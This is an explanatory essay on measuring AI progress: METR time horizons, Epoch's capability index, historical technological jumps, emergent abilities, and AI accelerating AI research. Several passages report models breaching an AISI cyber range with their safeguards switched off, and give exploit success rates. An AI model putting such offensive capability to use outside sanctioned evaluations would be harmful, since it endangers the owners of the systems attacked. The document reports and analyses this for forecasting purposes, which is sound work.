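Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, provides a test of the doubling times. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, notes that this is the upper edge of the range METR's tasks can measure. The table shows what each doubling time predicts for early April 2026. The first forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the second from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours.

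| Doubling time | From 1 hour in February 2025 | From 5.3 hours in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.2 hours | 8.6 hours |
| 131 days | 8.6 hours | 10.8 hours |
| 89 days | 24 hours | 15 hours |

Going from 1 hour to 16 takes four doublings, and 407 days separate the two models, so the horizon doubled at least every 102 days. The original seven-month trend was clearly too slow. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of METR's confidence interval, that trend predicts only 7.5 hours. From the same starting point, the 131-day trend predicts about 15 hours, so it remains plausible.

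The second column is a fairer test of the two faster trends, which METR estimated partly from models released during 2025. The 89-day trend comes closest to 16 hours. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about 3 to 12 hours, so any of the three doubling times is consistent with 16 hours.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for producing correct answers. Developers could expand this training very quickly when it used little of their computing budget, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The result for Mythos Preview suggests that the predicted slowdown hadn't begun by April 2026.

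### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, C, the benchmark's difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

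The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The zero is arbitrary, as with temperatures in Celsius, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80.

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the reasoning and non-reasoning models that set a new record on release. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and rises by about 6 points a year. The reasoning line rises by about 14 points a year, from OpenAI's o1-mini (137 points, September 2024) to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (162 points, June 2026). Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is partly between earlier and later models.

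Progress within the reasoning period has been steady. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.

A line fitted only to record-setters can hide a pause, because months without a record add no data. No model in the September data beat Fable 5 during the summer, while the extended trend rose to 165. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166. The trend reaches 166 in late September, and the score lies within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for any date from then until early December.

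### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough comparison of growth curves so far. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. The last column of the table shows what each curve would mean for METR's time horizon. Since Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means that the time horizon itself grows exponentially.

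| Curve | Formula | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | The doubling time is constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | a + bt, with different constants for each | The horizon can jump, then has a new constant doubling time |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with at most one change of b | The doubling time changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The doubling time shrinks slowly |
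| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Doublings per year rise by a fixed amount |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Doublings per year rise as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Doublings per year rise exponentially |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at t₀ |

To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a date in 2024 or early 2025 and used it to predict later results. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, for instance using only record-setting models or all major releases, to check that the frequency of releases didn't affect the result.

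Separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. The reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several continuously accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. Using separate lines also relies on hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to draw one for models that didn't exist yet.

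WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single line fit its data best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

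In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the ECI and found that progress accelerated from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The early bend is still compatible with a sudden change in September 2024, when those models arrived, because a continuous line can only fit a jump by starting to rise earlier. On the September 2026 trends, reasoning models began almost 5 points above the older line, and the two lines cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards.

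Forecasts depend heavily on whether the pace of growth changed once or keeps increasing. Suppose the time horizon now doubles in 131 days. If that doubling time stayed constant, the horizon would double ten times in the next 3.6 years and grow about a thousandfold. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into the same 3.6 years.

The ECI's steady rise since September 2024 favours a single change. A
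 forecast of faster growth also appears to have been too fast. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, projected that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, which Benjamin Todd derived from Anthropic's own version of the index. However, METR found that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, although part of that gain came from catching up with rivals.

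### How the same progress can be linear and exponential

METR and Epoch AI use essentially the same formula. Success depends on β(ln h − ln t) in METR's version and on a(C − D) in Epoch AI's. The ECI therefore corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI means exponential growth in the horizon.

The two scales also show a similar pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that 5 points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 80% probability. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which is almost exactly the doubling time METR found for the 50% horizon since 2023. At 6 points a year, it would double every ten months.

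Benchmark results can't show which scale is right. Epoch AI could replace C with a new index, K = 2^(C/5), and rewrite its formula in terms of K. The new formula would predict exactly the same benchmark scores, but K would grow sevenfold in every year that C rose by 14 points. The steady linear growth of the ECI therefore depends on the choice of C, and the same record would be exponential in K.

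Time horizons can't be added the way transistor counts can, so two agents with one-hour horizons don't make one with a two-hour horizon. METR similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

Taking either scale literally leads to odd conclusions. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Measured in hours, AI made as much progress in those two months as in its entire previous history. The same two models differ by less than 2 points on the ECI.

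Some conclusions hold on any reasonable scale. One is the order of the models, and another is a sudden change of speed. If y = f(C) is any smooth, increasing function of the index, then

dy/dt = f′(C) × dC/dt

If the index C suddenly rises twice as fast, so does y = f(C) for any smooth f, because f′(C) is the same just before and just after the change. But a different choice of f can straighten a gradual curve. Whether progress sped up abruptly in 2024 is therefore a better-defined question than whether it is exponential.

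That argument assumes the scale measures progress consistently over time. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If these tests separate strong models more sharply than older tests did, the index could rise faster without faster progress. METR's scale could have a similar flaw at the point where it switches from very short tasks to longer ones. WeirdML is a single benchmark with no such switch, and its lack of acceleration fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's. Deciding between the two would take more benchmarks that cover the periods before and after reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI names the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

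### Reliability above 50%

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that the main weakness of generative AI is unreliability, which a chart of 50% horizons doesn't address.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but grow at a similar rate. Its formula shows why. Setting P to 80% gives t = h/4^(1/β), so as long as β stays the same, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview, Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours, a quarter of 16, which implies a β of about 1. The same curve then gives these horizons at higher success rates:

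| Success rate | Time horizon | Delay in reaching 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 4 hours | 9 months |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 18 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 29 months |

The delays assume a doubling time of 131 days. On these figures, demanding 99% reliability sets AI back by more than two years but doesn't change the shape of its growth. But the last two rows are extrapolations. METR hasn't measured a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Marcus is right that nobody has the data to show whether reliability at that level follows the same trend.

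### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. They involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. METR rated how messy its longer tasks were on a 16-point scale. According to Second Thoughts, they averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

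Witkin also criticises the human timings, which he says come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges that its testers probably take longer than a professional would in an ordinary job, because they don't know the project. If every timing were ten times too long, Mythos Preview's horizon would be 1.6 hours instead of 16, and the doubling time would be unchanged. But errors that grow with the length of the task would make the trend too steep. Such errors are hard to rule out, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

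In *The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus, 2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected human time as a measure of their difficulty. One task, writing code to process payments, took people almost 24 hours on average and came with a 3,000-word specification. A task like this may take a long time because it has many rules, even if none of them is hard to follow.

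METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. So AI seems to be improving across fields, but its time horizon in software is a poor guide to its horizon in other fields.

Naam uses evidence from inside AI companies to calculate that, on real research tasks, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google, or about six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or about nine hours.

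Part of the gap comes from which humans AI is compared with. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR hires. Allowing for that leaves a gap of a factor of three or four. Naam's claim about growth is more serious, because exponential growth would soon close even a large gap. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would imply. Four months at one company is a short record, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. If the slower growth continued for another year, it would be strong evidence that benchmark trends don't carry over to real work.

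Richard Hanania, a commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, cites Naam's article in a dispute with a critic. The critic had used METR's chart and the ECI to argue for very short timelines. Hanania prefers market indicators, which avoid the problem of units because they are measured in money, but they measure adoption and economic value, not capability.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and by early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. Timothy B. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the model's apparent lead over GPT-5.2 could have been due to chance. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

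Marcus replied that the tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. A higher threshold is therefore useful for ranking the newest models, but it doesn't measure how long a task they can complete half the time. He also noted that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the broader ECI.

METR published new measurements in November 2026 that included much longer tasks and showed some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

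### Uneven abilities

The update also tested work that depends on judgement, and the models did worse on it. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because developers have no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

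A model's abilities differ even among subjects that are easy to score. GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 to 164. But Jaeho Lee reports that Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering. GPT-6 Astra's scores range from 164 in software to 170 in mathematics. At 14 points a year, that six-point difference equals about five months of progress.

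The gap between benchmarks and ordinary jobs is larger. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

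## Has generative AI advanced in jumps?

The broadest measures of AI capability have risen fairly steadily, but individual results often look like jumps. Leading models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and one scored 70.3% in November. Such a rise may mean that AI abruptly became much better at something, or that an ability that had been improving all along became good enough to register on the test.

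### Measuring a jump

One example of a jump measured in years of earlier progress involves superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any known material did this had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. The record stood at 35 kelvin in 1986, and a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin in 1987. The gain was worth

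(93 − 35)/0.41 ≈ 141 years

of earlier progress. Subtracting the year that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of about 140 years.

This yardstick suits slow trends better than fast ones. AI Impacts counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. The training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year, so a jump of that size would multiply it by 5^10, or almost 10 million. Months are a more useful unit for AI. The head start of the first reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index equaled about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

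### Jumps in the history of technology

Researchers at AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. They gathered candidates such as the cotton gin, chose measures with historical data and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. They found 88 discontinuities, including 39 "large" ones, each equal to at least a century of progress at the previous rate. But many of the trends had such noisy or sparse data that a departure from the trend meant little. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and, in the researchers' judgement, clear breaks with the past.

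| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
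| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Such jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, at an average rate of about one per thousand years of data. They accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in a trend. Because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump, these figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general.

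*A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 had a big discontinuity and guessed that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. AI Impacts' own figure was 32%, but the 8% estimate is based mostly on one person's reading of Wikipedia.

The jumps had several causes. Nuclear weapons exploited a newly discovered source of energy. Other jumps happened because someone pursued one feature at the expense of the rest. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, but they were small and were not accurate enough to hit a specific target within a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its holds. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities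 each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures.

The jump in the transatlantic speed record had a different cause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but ships kept the record because no plane could fly the 1,600 miles across the ocean. The first plane with enough range averaged 106 knots, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019). The record jumped because planes had gained enough range, although their speed had risen gradually over 16 years.

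A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconducting temperatures, for instance, rose by 5.7 kelvin per year after the jump. She called this pattern a quick observation that needed checking.

AI Impacts found no discontinuity in either of the two AI trends it examined. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network often credited with starting the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition.

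### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about jumps in language models when comparing models of different sizes. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, scores on a set of arithmetic problems were close to zero for versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then rose sharply for larger versions.

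In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that most of these leaps came from how researchers scored the models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for close answers. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores rose smoothly with model size. The team also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing harsh scoring rules.

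Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the success rate, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds about 80. On a test of 20 such tasks, a model with 70% accuracy would probably score zero, and its developers might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

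Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but they doubted that it explained every case. A 2024 study led by Zhengxiao Du at Tsinghua University partly supported them. It compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, scores rose above chance only once prediction error fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

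Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley found that extra training on a task makes the ability to do it emerge in smaller models. In some cases, this let them forecast whether the ability would emerge in models with up to four times as much training compute.

Scoring therefore explains many, but not all, of the reported leaps. The harsh score is often the one that matters in practice, because an accountant has little use for a nearly correct sum.

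### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that its models' progress had sped up. Anthropic had built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted one line to its earlier record-setting models and another to its later ones. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three models marked the break. Each fit used only a few models, and Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the newest model precisely.

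The size of the jump is easier to interpret than the slope. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of that trend.

Mythos Preview's lead may have been larger in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* had reached a more sceptical conclusion, partly because Mythos Preview was on trend on the CyberGym benchmark, where it scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But newer, harder tests showed a gap between the two models, and Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym didn't show it because both were close to the highest score it allows.

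Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. It's less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to look for vulnerabilities, and more searching would have found more of them even with an older model. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

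Todd considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals. The company might have used an unusually large amount of training compute. The model might have learned general skills that will keep speeding up progress on long tasks, or AI might already have been accelerating Anthropic's research. He found the first two the most plausible.

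Mythos Preview's price is part of the evidence that extra compute caused the jump. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on at least as much text, it needed at least five times the compute, an increase that normally takes a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, also thought we should expect a larger model to be above the trend. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers, which it did not describe, and said it didn't know whether the faster pace would last.

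To test whether Mythos Preview had made six months of progress in two, Todd proposed checking whether it could complete tasks of about 6 hours with 80% reliability. The measured figure was 4 hours, less than he expected but about four times his figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

A lasting acceleration should also have put later models further above the trend. In June, Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above Epoch AI's public trend line, a lead of about two weeks. The line was fitted to data that included Fable 5, which makes the gap slightly smaller. The public index may also give less weight to long programming tasks than Anthropic's does, so an acceleration there could fail to show up. But the evidence fits a one-off gain of about half a year better than a lasting acceleration. The gain looks real because it appeared across many tests of varying difficulty, which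 crossing a single threshold wouldn't explain.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal. When the nonprofit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles. Scores depend on the harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and passes on its moves.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
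|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The September score on the standard harness comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September score on OpenAI's harness comes from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% figure in *ARC Prize 2026*.

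GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose almost fivefold when only the harness changed. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, whereas OpenAI's kept it and summarised older material. Much of the difference therefore came from memory, because a model that forgets what its last move revealed will struggle to work out the rules, however well it reasons.

The scores also changed far more than general capability did. Between March and September, the record on Epoch AI's index rose at about its usual pace. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were half a point apart on that index, yet one scored almost four times as high as the other on the standard harness.

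Nobody can say how many years early the ARC-AGI-3 results arrived, because the test has no earlier trend. The best explanation is that models improved steadily until they could work out the rules, although they may also have become better at exploring unfamiliar environments unusually fast. A high score doesn't require a leading commercial model. According to Faisal, the winner of the test's 2026 competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that can run offline.

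### The network that no model was expected to beat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

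The test is all-or-nothing, because a model must recover a scrambled administrator password to succeed. Such scoring can hide gradual progress. On an earlier AISI network with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22, an increase of 38%. According to AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, so the rate of complete successes rose from zero to 30%.

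Graded tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also show a smaller change than Zero Energy does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates on attacks against real software and hardware, and on simulated attacks from start to finish:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

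GPT-5.6 Sol could already do some of this work, but success rates at least doubled at every level except the hardest between models released about two months apart. A slight improvement would more likely have taken Zero Energy from no successes to a few. The result therefore probably reflects both a threshold and an unusually large gain in ability.

AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier networks. This could be a new ability, but the earlier networks had planted routes, so models had less need for such research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a router error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

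AISI's surprise may be due as much to its forecasts as to the models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models exceeded its earlier projections. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Steady growth at the faster rate would look like a series of jumps to a forecaster using the slower one.

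## Does AI that speeds up AI research break the historical pattern?

Moore's law stayed on schedule because chipmakers kept adding researchers. If AI systems can do the research themselves, AI might escape that constraint. The argument has four steps:

1. Earlier technologies helped people build the next generation, but people did the research, and their number grows slowly.
2. AI systems can do some of the research on AI, and may come to do most of it.
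3. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, and can upgrade them all with each new model.
4. Each improvement therefore adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress speeds up.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. They argue that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI adds research effort, or because research may need something that AI can't supply.

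Chips are a partial precedent. Engineers have long used computers to lay out and check new circuits, so each generation of processors has helped them design the next. That feedback was too weak to replace the extra researchers, so whether AI breaks the pattern depends on how strong its feedback is.

AI speeding up AI research is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term doesn't always imply a break from the historical pattern. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential or to run without people.

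### When feedback accelerates growth and when it fades

Cunningham and colleagues build on a standard economic model of innovation. In a simplified version, A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort (people, experiments and AI agents combined) and k is a constant:

growth rate of A = kR/A^β

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

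Now suppose that the number of people and chips stays fixed, but that better AI raises research effort in proportion to A^s. The formula becomes

growth rate of A = kA^(s − β)

Each doubling takes 2^(β − s) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if s is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal and slows if s is smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The table uses that value and assumes the first doubling takes a year. Times are in months.

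| Doubling | No feedback (s = 0) | s = 0.6 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 28 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 36 | 12 | 3 |

Without feedback, efficiency grows linearly. With s at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months.

The column for 0.6 is close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where s is about 6.5 times the gain in research productivity from each extra point. Feedback sustains an acceleration only if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, though they think the gain has been rising. They call the calculation very rough, and it assumes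 that research effort still only triples each year. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing faster than efficiency, β is above 1 and the threshold is higher.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably, because companies keep adding people and chips. Suppose these additions alone would triple research effort every year. With s at 0.6, algorithmic progress would run at 1.7 times its old pace after one year and 2.1 times after two, then level off at 2.5 times. A faster pace alone therefore doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself.

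An acceleration can also start and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process hasn't changed. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its efficiency.

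### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. At Anthropic's invitation, METR's staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the study at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and counts of code. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

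METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That amounts to about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's own estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 and excluded the newest models.

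METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom made important contributions on its own.

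Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said revealing the causes would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could publish its conclusions freely and state that they depended on hidden evidence. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that its team disagreed about how to interpret the data.

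METR also explained how its figure might be wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. But the figure could be too low if automating more of the research is already speeding up progress further.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's share of the acceleration raises the overall pace 1.7-fold. But if training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute supplies more than half of normal progress. Since compute growth hasn't sped up, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as normal to raise the overall pace 1.7-fold. In the growth model with s at 0.6, it could never exceed 2.5 times its normal speed.

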